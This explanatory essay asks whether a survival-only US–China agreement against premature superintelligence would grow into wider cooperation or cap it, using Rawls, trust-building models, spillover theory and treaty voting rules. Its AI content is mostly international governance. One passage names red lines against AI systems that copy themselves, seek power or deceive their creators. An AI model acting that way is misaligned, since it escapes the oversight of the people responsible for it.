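# Does agreement on survival alone lead to deeper cooperation or cap it?

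## What a survival-only agreement is and what the dispute is about

A minimal survival consensus is an agreement among parties with conflicting values that covers only avoiding a shared catastrophe. The parties may disagree about justice, religion, markets or democracy and still agree that none of them wants a nuclear war or a runaway technology. Some scholars and diplomats expect such agreements to build trust and institutions that later extend to fairness and flourishing, while others expect them to limit the parties' ambitions to survival.

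*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of a pact against losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely. The coalition would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and track the specialised chips that large runs need. A stripped-down, survival-only version would have no terms on who will own the wealth that AI produces, who may use the strongest systems, or what governments may do with them at home, and Washington and Beijing would go on disagreeing about all of that. Actual diplomacy is far from such a pact. The dialogue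 and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

The signatories need not share a reason for signing. Scher and colleagues fear AI systems that escape human control, but they expect others to support a halt out of worry about unemployment, war or misuse. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways people who disagree deeply can live under common terms. A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping. In an overlapping consensus, people with different world-views accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus in stages.

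A pact can be survival-only in its terms and still have wider effects. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, wants a treaty on AI catastrophe free of any value that some states reject, yet she grants that even this minimum presupposes the worth of human life and conflicts with immediate corporate profit. Such a pact also affects distributive questions, meaning who gets what share of wealth, power and access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry, and they would put the United States and China on the council that governs everybody else. Even if a pact leaves out how to divide future gains, its drafters still have to decide who bears the burden of restraint.

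### Depth, breadth and participation

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a political science paper, defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Two pacts with the same signatories and subject can differ in depth because of their training limits alone. A ban on training above 10^24 operations would be deep, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much. A pact with a limit that no company plans to reach for a decade would be shallow.

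Breadth is how many issues an agreement covers. If the limit went back to 10^24 and a new chapter obliged both powers to pay part of their AI profits into a fund for workers who lose their jobs, the pact would be broader than the original, but its rules on training would be the same. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, call this dimension scope and observe that states sometimes enlarge it to make a deal possible. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Bargains like this use issue linkage, which makes agreement on one question conditional on agreement on another.

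Participation is how many of the parties that matter have joined, and the same rules provide very different amounts of safety depending on who signs. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused together but could not bind anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

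An agreement can grow along any of these dimensions, and the kinds of growth are easy to confuse. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice asked states to begin with "a minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures" and to go further in the long run. By going further they meant stronger and more global governance of the same risks, so an agreement that followed all their recommendations could still be survival-only. The terms also vary between papers. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses "breadth" to mean inclusive membership, and *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, uses "widening" to mean admitting more states. In the dispute over survival agreements, widening means taking up new issues.

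*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) used more than 200 global environmental treaties to test many scholars' assumption that negotiators must weaken a global treaty to get more countries to join. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, and treaties that promised financial or technical assistance attracted more. Assistance is a transfer to the members that need it, so negotiators who refuse to discuss who gets what may be giving up a useful way to recruit members. However, the sample included only treaties that had already come through negotiation, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never get that far.

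### The two claims as comparisons

The floor claim is that a minimal agreement makes later, wider agreement more likely than it would otherwise have been, and the ceiling claim is that it makes it less likely. Both claims compare what happens with a minimal agreement to what happens without one, and only one of these takes place.

Let *p* be the chance of a wider agreement within thirty years if the two powers sign the narrow pact, and *q* the chance if they do not. The floor claim is then *p* > *q* and the ceiling claim is *p* < *q*. Without the narrow pact, the powers may keep racing, or they may hold out for a full bargain that settles shares along with safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 20 per cent chance of striking the full bargain at once and, if they fail, a 5 per cent chance of striking it later. Then *q* = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. The floor claim would be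 right if the narrow pact had a 30 per cent chance of widening, and the ceiling claim would be right if it had a 15 per cent chance. The dispute is therefore partly about what would happen without the narrow pact. People who see the race as the only alternative will tend to favour the floor claim, while people who think the full bargain was within reach will tend to favour the ceiling claim.

Part of the floor claim is true by arithmetic, because parties must survive to reach any further agreement. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Suppose that rivals who survive have a 24 per cent chance of wider agreement, with or without a survival pact. Without the pact, their overall chance is 0.90 × 0.24, or about 22 per cent. A pact that removed the danger would raise it to 24 per cent without creating any trust. The interesting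 dispute is whether a pact does more than keep the parties alive.

A pact that later widened therefore does not prove the floor claim. If *p* is 0.15 and *q* is 0.24, the pact makes wider agreement less likely, yet it still widens about one time in seven. Koremenos and colleagues mention the 1965 deal between the United States and Canada on trade in cars, which the two governments eventually absorbed into the North American Free Trade Agreement. The car deal may have helped bring about the general agreement, but two neighbours with that much commerce might have negotiated one anyway, conceivably sooner if the carmakers had still been waiting for a deal. A pact that never widened does not prove the ceiling claim either. If *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.02, the pact makes wider agreement five times as likely, but nine times out of ten it still does not widen.

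A further difficulty is that governments choose which agreements to sign. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the likelihood that her own orchestras switched to easier music. Similarly, states seldom spend years negotiating treaties they expect to break. This selection can make a survival pact appear to deepen or cap cooperation when it did neither. Rivals may sign because their relations are already improving, and the improving relations may then produce the later agreements too. Or they may sign because every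 wider proposal has failed, in which case the pact is not the reason that wider talks fail.

Bayer's argument has the same problem. She supports a treaty without contested values by pointing out that international bodies that do not discuss values, such as the engineering association IEEE, cooperate more successfully. But those bodies may also have easier tasks.

A good record of compliance with a narrow pact is weak evidence for the floor claim as well. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and are each tempted to cheat on any deal to lower them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions,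 but the pattern means that two powers' record of keeping an easy promise gives little reason to think they would keep a more demanding one, such as a promise to share the proceeds of AI.

Researchers have tried to score environmental treaties against what would have happened without them. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend a scale that runs from 0, for what would have happened with no agreement, to 1, for the best result the parties could jointly have reached. If a country would have emitted 100 tonnes of a pollutant without a treaty, emits 70 with it and could at best have got down to 40, the treaty scores (100 − 70) / (100 − 40), or 0.5. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, objected that the method still doesn't solve the basic problems with either end of the scale. Hovi and colleagues admit that hard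 problems remain but maintain that nobody can avoid counterfactual reasoning, which seems right. The upper end is even harder to set for a survival pact because the parties disagree about what the best result would be, so the same pact could score near 1 for avoiding disaster and near 0 for fairness.

### Four outcomes

Once the two powers have signed, the pact may widen. The officials who inspect each other's chips get used to working together, and after some years they start to negotiate about access to AI systems, then about compensation for workers. The pact may also stand still, with both sides keeping it but adding nothing, in a case where they would not have reached a wider agreement without it either. It may crowd out a wider agreement that they would otherwise have reached, because leaders announce that they have dealt with AI, and the money, staff and public attention that would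 have gone into broader aims go elsewhere. Finally, the pact may collapse because one side cheats or withdraws.

An outside observer can tell standing still from crowding out only by judging what would otherwise have happened. The distinction matters because crowding out supports the ceiling claim and standing still does not. Both sides will warn that the pact could collapse, those who want more in it because states with no share in the gains have little reason to stay, and those who want less because states could quarrel over shares.

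An agreement can also have one outcome at first and another later. Governments renegotiated and expanded the military confidence-building measures of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act several times, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under that document.

### The positions and what divides them

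Whether a survival-only agreement leads to deeper cooperation or caps it is a factual question, separate from the moral question of whether it would be acceptable to stop at survival. People can combine their answers to the two questions in any way. A diplomat may be convinced that the pact will cap cooperation and still sign it gladly, because she thinks survival is worth that limit. Her colleague may expect the pact to lead to deeper cooperation and still think that a world that stopped at survival would be terrible.

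There are three main positions. The first is that a minimal agreement grows, as Bayer hopes when she proposes starting at "level zero" and adding optional protocols on other goals later. The second is that it caps ambition, because the least ambitious party sets the terms and everyone then calls them a success. The third is that survival and basic security are the most that parties with conflicting values should demand of one another, and that pressing for more would be a mistake even if it worked.

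They disagree first about how much is lost if agreement stops at survival. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value, so humanity may have suffered one even if it survives under permanent tyranny. The size of the loss depends partly on lock-in, which is when a state of affairs, good or bad, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Stopping at survival for a few decades does far less harm if later generations can repair an unjust settlement than if they cannot.

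They also read history differently, since some treaties widened and others did not, and it is rarely clear what would have happened without them. A related psychological and political disagreement is whether partial success weakens the effort to go further or encourages people to try for more.

The remaining question is whether agreement on shares can wait until AI is safe. Those who would wait argue that a quarrel over wealth could delay a pact that everybody needs. Their critics reply that parties should bargain before they sign. What a party can get depends on its fallback, which is what it would have without an agreement, and on its bargaining leverage, which is its ability to win concessions because its refusal would hurt the other side. A country whose signature the great powers need today has leverage that it may lose once it signs. The worry is greatest if one actor might gain a decisive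 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others, because that actor would no longer need to offer anyone a share.

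## The case that a minimal agreement grows

A minimal agreement can widen only if something changes after the parties sign it. John Rawls described how people divided by religion could come to keep a truce for better reasons than they had for making it. Game theorists have modelled how wary partners learn to rely on each other by starting small. The political scientist Ernst Haas argued that joint institutions create new tasks and new supporters for cooperation, even if nobody's convictions change. Each argument depends on conditions that a survival pact between rival powers may not meet.

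### From truce to shared principle

In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Rawls (1987) argues in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that any toleration between them was only a modus vivendi, because either side would have ended it once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the shared principles even when their own group becomes strong enough to impose its views.

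Rawls supposes that people first accept toleration reluctantly, because the only alternative is endless civil war. His 1987 article goes straight from there to an overlapping consensus. His 1993 book *Political Liberalism* adds a stage in between, a constitutional consensus, in which people agree on the political procedures of democracy, including the right to vote and freedom of political speech. Rossi (2010) notes in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* that people at this stage must already think these institutions good in themselves. But they have not yet agreed on fair shares, or on the ideals that might justify the procedures.

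The move from truce to constitutional consensus relies on the looseness of most people's beliefs. Few believers have worked out whether toleration follows from their religion, is compatible with it or contradicts it. They can therefore come to value toleration for the peace it brings before they ask whether it fits their creed. If they later notice a conflict, Rawls thinks they may well revise the creed. He suggests that people find it hard to believe that others are damned after long cooperating with them on fair terms.

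Working institutions help a minimal agreement grow. When a constitution settles basic rights once and for all, politics becomes less dangerous because groups have less reason to fear losing those rights at the next shift in power. Opponents can check each other's arguments if everyone reasons from common sense and uncontroversial science, and governing together gives them practice in compromise. Rawls also assumes that people tend to trust others who visibly try to do their part, and that this trust grows the longer an arrangement succeeds. After centuries of intolerance, it was natural to think that a society needed a single religion to hold together, and people learned otherwise only by practicing toleration successfully.

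Rawls relies on different pressures to move people from a constitutional consensus to an overlapping one. Once elections work, a religious group that wants a majority has to win over people outside its faith, so it needs arguments they can accept. As it makes those arguments, it gradually develops a view of justice that does not depend on its own scriptures. Gaps in the existing agreement add to the pressure. If citizens have settled how to vote but not how far freedom of conscience extends or what society owes the poor, quarrels over these questions can endanger the voting procedures too.

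How much of this supports the floor claim depends on what changes as the agreement develops. In the 1987 article, the institutions that people accept as a truce already guarantee basic liberties and give all citizens adequate means to use them. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, similarly describes the path in *Political Liberalism* as one where the institutions stay fixed while citizens' motives for supporting them change. On that reading, an agreement could go from a truce to an overlapping consensus without covering any new issues. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, highlights a part of *Political Liberalism* that better supports the floor claim. An overlapping consensus is broader than a constitutional one because it also covers freedom of conscience, equality of opportunity and fair distribution.

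Whether people with conflicting values can take that last step is disputed. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that they could agree on fair procedures but would always disagree about just outcomes. A conservative and a socialist, for example, might both accept an election result but never agree on a fair tax. Cohen replies that democracy is itself a substantive ideal, so if diverse moral views leave room for agreement on democratic procedures, they leave room for agreement on distribution too. He stresses the "if", since a nihilist could accept the parallel and conclude that agreement is impossible on both. His argument also shows only that wider agreement is possible, while the floor claim requires that it become more likely.

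A survival pact starts with much less than Rawls's citizens do. Rawls grants that institutions can win some allegiance by securing what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the minimum content of natural law, roughly the basic protections that people need to survive together, and a survival pact could win allegiance of this sort. But Rawls traces the growth of principled commitment to what else liberal institutions provide, such as equal rights and habits of public argument, and a pact that only limits training runs provides neither. Its success would also be harder to see than an end to religious killing, because a catastrophe that a treaty has prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

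Rawls expects the change to take generations, but Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone might gain only a couple of years.

Rawls (2001) gives another reason for caution in *Justice as Fairness*, where he calls a view of justice "political in the wrong way" if its designers simply look for a workable compromise between existing interests. Drafters of a survival pact look for such a compromise, since they ask what Washington and Beijing already want and write down the overlap. The pact could still develop into something better, as toleration did after beginning as a truce. But Rawls's theory gives the drafters no assurance that their terms are the right starting point.

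### Whether self-interest can hold the truce together

Rawls says that an arrangement resting on self-interest or group interest alone cannot be stable. This is a problem for his own account, because the truce has to last for generations before better motives can replace self-interest. As Basu sets out the problem, citizens have reason to treat each other fairly only if they expect the same in return, and in a truce they all know that the others are calculating their own advantage. Rawls answers that institutions that work well for long enough will draw out habits of fairness. But if the institutions cannot last without those habits, it is unclear how they get through the early years.

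Basu replies that prudence can do more than Rawls allowed. She draws on formal models of democracies that survive because it is in people's interest to obey the rules. In these models, the rules limit what a government may do, and every large group expects to do better in the long run inside the system than outside it. Citizens must also be willing to defend other people's rights as well as their own, and must expect others to do the same.

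A selfish person can have a reason to defend a stranger's rights. Suppose a governing party cancels the vote in a province that supports the opposition. The party's own voters gain from this in the short run. But if they let it pass, people in that province will have no reason to help them when a later government threatens their rights. Voters who see this will oppose the cancellation, even though doing so somewhat hurts their own side, and a party that expects them to object will probably not try it. Basu borrows two terms from the political theorist Danielle Allen to distinguish two kinds of self-interest. People who pursue their interests in a "rivalrous" way ignore the effect on others, while those who do so in an "equitable" way take care to keep others willing to cooperate.

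This is a good answer to Rawls about citizens, but Basu does not extend it to treaties. She rejects his comparison between a democratic truce and a treaty between hostile states because power shifts differently in the two cases. A democratic constitution sets how parties gain and lose power, so a party that loses an election can wait for the next one. A treaty does not control how states gain and lose power, and no common authority can punish a state that cheats.

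The problem is worse in a pact between two great powers, because either can end it alone. In a democracy, people who want to overthrow the system have to organise a large group, which gives everyone else a chance to stop them. Some of Basu's reasoning still applies, since a government that wants its rival to keep reporting dangerous training runs has a reason to keep reporting its own. But that reason lasts only as long as the government values the exchange more than what it could gain by breaking it, and a sudden lead in AI could change that within months.

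Even where Basu is right, she shows only that self-interest can keep an agreement alive, and the floor claim also requires the agreement to grow. If prudence is enough to hold citizens together, they have less need to develop shared principles. Real truces may contain more than prudence, though. The political theorist John Horton, whom Rossi quotes, describes a modus vivendi as a mixture of morality and power. Rossi counts an agreement as a modus vivendi as long as even one party, such as a sizeable minority, keeps it for prudential reasons. So one power could come to honour a survival pact on principle while the other still kept it out of self-interest. That might lead the second power to trust the first, as Rawls's psychology suggests, or to take advantage of it.

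### Trust built by small stakes

Rivals can also learn to cooperate without changing their values, by finding out whether the other side keeps its word. Suppose a party gains 10 from a large exchange if its partner is reliable and loses 15 if not. The party cannot tell which kind of partner it faces and considers both equally likely, so the expected value of the exchange is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, and a sensible party refuses it. Half the time, the partner it refuses is reliable and it misses a gain of 10.

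Now suppose the two sides first try an exchange at one tenth of the stakes. A reliable partner brings a gain of 1 in the trial and 10 in the large exchange that follows. If unreliable partners cheat in the trial, the party loses 1.5 and walks away. The plan is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.75 on average. The trial alone loses 0.25 on average, but it lets the party find out who can be trusted with the large exchange while risking only a small loss.

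Whether cooperation grows or stays capped in this model depends on when unreliable partners cheat. If they all behave well until the stakes are large, the trial goes smoothly with everyone, so the party learns nothing from it. The odds are still even, the large exchange is still worth −2.5, and the party still refuses it. The two sides might repeat the small exchange every year, gaining 1 each time, without ever going further.

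In the intermediate case, suppose a share *c* of unreliable partners cheat early and the rest wait. After a trial without cheating, the chance that the partner is reliable is 1 / (2 − *c*). The large exchange is worth making only if that chance is above 0.6, which requires *c* to be more than one third. If half of the unreliable partners cheat early, the plan is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 14 = 1.625. The 14 is the loss of 15 when a partner behaves in the trial and cheats afterwards, less the 1 already gained. The calculation assumes that the party notices when a partner cheats. If violations can go unseen, as they might with secret training runs, the large exchange is worth making only if more than a third of unreliable partners both cheat in the trial and get caught.

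A first agreement therefore builds justified trust only if an untrustworthy partner would be tempted to break it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 is a poor test. A government that meant to break a training limit at the decisive moment could report accidents honestly for years beforehand while giving up little. Downs and colleagues found this weakness in easy promises generally. A register of advanced chips would be a better test, because a government that wants a secret stock later has to leave some chips off the register now, and inspectors could catch it while the stakes were still low.

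In the model, a partner's reliability is also fixed. But a government that was sincere in the trial may have new leaders, or a new technical lead, by the time of the large exchange. Experimenters have tested starting small with volunteers, who, unlike governments, are the same people from one round to the next.

The argument for starting small favours agreements that begin with small commitments, whether or not they are narrow in scope. A survival-only pact with a strict training limit is narrow, but it puts the largest stakes first, because a party that keeps the limit while its rival secretly breaks it could lose everything. Someone who wants to build trust gradually might prefer to begin with a modest deal on something else, such as medical uses of AI, and agree on the training limit later. For the argument to favour starting with survival, the first steps must be small and able to expose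 cheating.

### Tasks that lead to other tasks

Ernst Haas developed his theory of spillover in the 1950s from the early institutions of European integration. He argued that when governments give a joint body one task, they often find that it cannot do that task well without taking on related ones. Business associations, unions and officials also start to look to the joint body for what they want, and they press their governments to give it more to do. Cooperation can then spread further than anyone first intended.

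In an AI pact, the process might begin with inspectors whose only job is to count advanced chips. They find they cannot keep count without customs records, so the two powers set up a joint office to exchange them. Companies that respect the training limit then complain about competitors who obtain chips through third countries, and ask for common export rules. The third countries want something in return for enforcing those rules, perhaps computing time for their hospitals and universities. The agency supports their request because it needs their help. Negotiators are now discussing who gets access to AI, although nobody set out to make the pact fairer or changed their view of justice.

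Critics known as intergovernmentalists reply that governments remain in control throughout. Stanley Hoffmann objected in the 1960s that states would let cooperation spread through economic and technical matters but would stop it at security and foreign policy. In the 1990s, Andrew Moravcsik argued that the major steps in European integration came from bargains between governments that wanted them mainly for their own economic reasons, and that joint officials mattered much less than Haas had thought. Haas had already conceded, after Charles de Gaulle obstructed the European institutions in the 1960s, that a determined national leader could halt the process. Any one government can do so when a new task needs every member's consent.

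A survival pact on AI would begin in the area that Hoffmann expected governments to guard most closely. This might help, since governments that had already admitted foreign inspectors to their data centres might find joint customs records a small addition. But they seem more likely to define the inspectors' powers narrowly, to keep one task from leading to another. If military planners worry that chip counts reveal too much, they will fight any proposal to share the counts with a trade office.

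Haas also expected spillover to work best among industrial societies with many independent interest groups and little ideological conflict. The United States and China are both industrial societies, but they are deeply divided by ideology, and Chinese companies have little freedom to lobby an international agency against Beijing's wishes. The pressure for new tasks might therefore come from only one side. New constituencies, such as companies that do well under the existing limits, may also oppose any change to those limits, particularly one that obliges them to share their profits.

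### How the argument appears in AI policy

Some advocates of limited agreement on AI draw on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who in the 1990s described "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two judges may agree that a city must allow a protest march, one because she believes in a right to free expression and the other because he thinks open debate leads to better government. Sunstein thought such agreements saved time and allowed people with deep disagreements to live together. He also thought that leaving the theory open gave moral views room to develop, which is close to the floor claim.

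Such agreements suit problems that are urgent and disagreements that nobody expects to resolve soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, since its drafters accepted a common list of rights for very different philosophical and religious reasons. In AI policy, some researchers have proposed similar agreements between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups might support limits on technology that manipulates citizens, the first to protect people's autonomy today and the second for fear that a future regime could use it to make its values permanent.

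Supporters of this approach point to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They kept to shared policy goals, built relationships with officials at home and scientists in the Soviet Union, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. This shows how agreement on a concrete aim can give experts influence. It is weaker evidence that such agreement grows, since the scientists aimed for a single treaty and achieved it.

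Researchers who favour incompletely theorized agreements on AI accept that such agreements are a stopgap. An agreement may break down over a question the parties never discussed, or it may contain only vague principles. It may also come too soon, cutting short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. This last risk is a version of the ceiling claim, and it depends on whether anyone reopens the conversation afterwards.

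Leaving reasons aside works when people want the same policy for different reasons, as the two judges do, but in a dispute over who gets what, people usually want different policies. If one country wants the profits from AI to stay with the companies that earn them and another wants a global fund, they cannot reach agreement by declining to discuss their reasons. They can sign a survival pact that does not mention profits, but this only postpones the disagreement.

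The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists, offer a more concrete proposal for growth. Participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The group first met in England in 2023. Gardels reports that in Beijing in 2024 it agreed on red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. At its third meeting, in Venice, it considered the institutions that would enforce those red lines.

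The Venice statement calls for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would first get states to adopt model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs that call for a stronger response). Over time, it could set standards and commit to methods for verifying that states apply them at home. States could enforce the standards on each other through incentives and penalties, such as limiting access to their markets to states that comply. The statement also calls for independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

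This plan combines several of the mechanisms that might make an agreement grow. Registration and disclosure are small first steps that can expose a partner hiding its systems, and better verification would make exposure more likely. The international body would take on new tasks as its members gained experience, much as Haas expected, though here the scientists name the later tasks in advance. Domestic rules would also tighten as systems became more dangerous, even if the states trusted each other no more than before. Developers of models with limited capabilities would face only light testing, while those whose models crossed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the probability of harm is low. But governments would first have to adopt those rules, and they would have to agree again to give the international body stronger powers later.

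The scientists' agreement grew from one meeting to the next, and Gardels calls the Venice consensus the most substantive so far. That is weak evidence about states, because the scientists were already worried about the same dangers and would bear little of the burden of what they proposed. Gardels finds a more encouraging precedent in the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists from East and West. He credits them with influencing the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 missile treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. If he is right, a dialogue about one danger helped governments deal with several others over the following decades. However, cooperation mostly spread from one kind of weapon to another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went furthest towards distributive questions, because it offered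 peaceful nuclear technology.

Gardels also thinks that commercial investment and national security fears have put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". The companies and ministries he has in mind are already organised and well funded, while the constituency that a new safety body might create does not yet exist. Even the Venice plan's later safety measures would have to overcome resistance from these companies and ministries. The plan would use access to markets to win compliance, but the body would not be responsible for deciding who should share in the wealth AI produces.

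## The case that a minimal agreement caps ambition

A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can usually refuse to join. If the treaty cannot work without that government, the others have to offer terms it will accept, so many scholars expect international agreements to settle at the lowest common denominator. This would explain why a first agreement is small, but a small agreement caps ambition only if signing it makes a larger one less likely.

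### The least enthusiastic party

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal formulated what he called the law of the least ambitious program. It holds that states will cooperate only as far as the least enthusiastic of them accepts, provided that they do not link the measure to other issues. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) identifies three assumptions behind the law. States decide by unanimity or consensus, so a measure needs the consent of every state it is meant to bind. They are rational, judging each option by the consequences they expect. And they care only about their own gains, neither valuing nor resenting what others get.

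Suppose three states are negotiating a common limit on how many very large AI training runs each may carry out in a year. The strict state wants a limit of 2, the middle state wants 5 and the lax state wants 9. Without an agreement, each would carry out 12. For simplicity, assume that a state is worse off the further the common number is from the one it wants. The lax state would be 3 away from its preferred number if the talks failed, but 4 away with a limit of 5 and 7 away with a limit of 2, so it vetoes both limits. The other two states prefer 9 to 12 and care only about their own results, so all three agree on 9.

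The lax state would accept any limit above 6, because it prefers all of these to failure. If the strict state could convincingly threaten to reject anything looser than 7, it might get 7. So the law rules out limits of 2 and 5, but where the parties settle between 6 and 9 depends on their skill and nerve.

Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law applies less widely than scholars often suppose, partly because some international bodies vote by majority. If two votes out of three were enough, the states in the example would choose 5, because the strict and middle states prefer it to 9, and the middle and lax states prefer it to 2. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree on catalytic converters for small cars when they needed unanimity, but they adopted an ambitious rule after switching to majority voting. Underdal later added that only a state whose participation is indispensable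 has a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had rejected it. But the United States and China are probably both indispensable to a pact against dangerous AI, and neither is likely to let other countries outvote it.

States can also pay a reluctant party to change its position. Moving from 9 to 5 would make the lax state worse off by 4 and each of the other two better off by 4. If a unit is worth the same amount of money to all three, the other two could together pay the lax state between 4 and 8, and everyone would gain. European governments used compensation less directly in the 1980s, when Britain was the least ambitious party in talks on pollution from large combustion plants. They compensated the governments that had sided with Britain, which left Britain isolated, and it gave way.

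Negotiators who refuse to discuss who gets what can't offer concessions on that question in exchange for a stricter training limit. They may have to accept a looser limit, so a narrow agenda can make an agreement less safe as well as less fair.

The order of voting matters too. Suppose the states must choose between limits of 7 and 9, all three prefer either limit to failure, and nobody can credibly threaten to walk out. If they vote on 7 first, the lax state vetoes it, knowing the others will then accept 9. If they vote on 9 first, the strict state vetoes it, knowing the lax state will then accept 7. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get the more ambitious limit, without changing any state's preferences, by putting 9 to a vote first.

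### How the veto protects an existing rule

Underdal assumed that each state acts on its own if the talks fail. That is usually true of a first agreement, but once a rule exists, it often stays in force until the members agree to change it. Hovi and Sprinz point out that unanimity then lets the rule's strongest supporter block any change. Suppose the three states have adopted the limit of 9 and the lax state later wants 11. The strict state can block the increase under the same voting rule that kept the first agreement modest.

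The United Nations Security Council imposed economic sanctions on Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions, and once they were in place, any of them could veto their removal. Similarly, in the European Union's treaty negotiations of 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by Britain tried to limit the European Court of Justice's powers over governments that break European law. They failed because treaty amendments needed unanimous support, but the same requirement let them block any amendment that gave the court more power.

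This protection supports part of the floor claim, since a minimal agreement that is hard to repeal gives later negotiators something to build on. But it also supports the ceiling claim, because the agreement changes what each state gets if later talks fail. Before the three states signed, failure meant 12 training runs each, and the lax state would have accepted a limit of 7 to avoid that. Once the limit of 9 is in force, failure means keeping 9, which is what the lax state wants, so it has no reason to accept 7. By signing, the strict state gave up its only threat, though it lost little if it could never have held out for 7.

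The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a similar problem in the 1980s, which he called the joint-decision trap. He had studied West Germany, where the federal government often needed the consent of the regional governments, and saw the same pattern in the European Community. When circumstances change and a policy stops working well, the members cannot revise it as long as one of them still prefers it. A limit on training runs would be vulnerable to this. Developers keep learning to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation, so a limit that was strict enough in its first year might be far too loose by its fifth.

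States can escape Scharpf's trap. Hovi and Sprinz note that European environmental policy expanded while governments still needed unanimity. New evidence of danger might also convince the lax state to want a tighter limit, and it would then have no reason to veto one.

The protection also depends on members having much to lose by leaving. If the lax state wants 11 and can withdraw, it can threaten to end the pact unless the others relax the limit. The threat is believable because the lax state would rather return to 12 than stay at 9, and the others would rather accept 11 than return to 12. As Hovi and Sprinz observe, a country may lose less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving the European Union, which brings its members many other benefits. A survival pact with nothing else attached would be closer to the environmental treaty.

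Hovi and Sprinz also reproduce figures on environmental regimes from a database that Breitmeier, Young and Zürn analysed in 2006. The figures compare the decision rules in the agreements with those that members actually use.

| Decision rule | Formal rule (% of 1,634 entries) | Rule in practice (% of 1,291 entries) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unanimity | 27 | 21 |
| Consensus | 20 | 58 |
| Qualified majority | 22 | 8 |
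| Simple majority | 3 | 1 |
| Other voting, weighted or unweighted | 3 | 0 |
| Right to opt out or object | 10 | 7 |
| No decision rule | 14 | 3 |

Unanimity and consensus account for 47 per cent of the formal rules but 79 per cent of the rules used in practice. Drafters who write majority voting into a treaty therefore cannot count on members to use it. Some of the consensus may come from minorities who give way because they expect to lose a vote, and in those cases the least enthusiastic party does not determine the outcome, even without a vote.

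### Depth against participation

Negotiators who cannot persuade a reluctant state can go ahead without it, and the smaller group may then agree to do more. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation. It matters for a survival pact because one absent country might cause the catastrophe.

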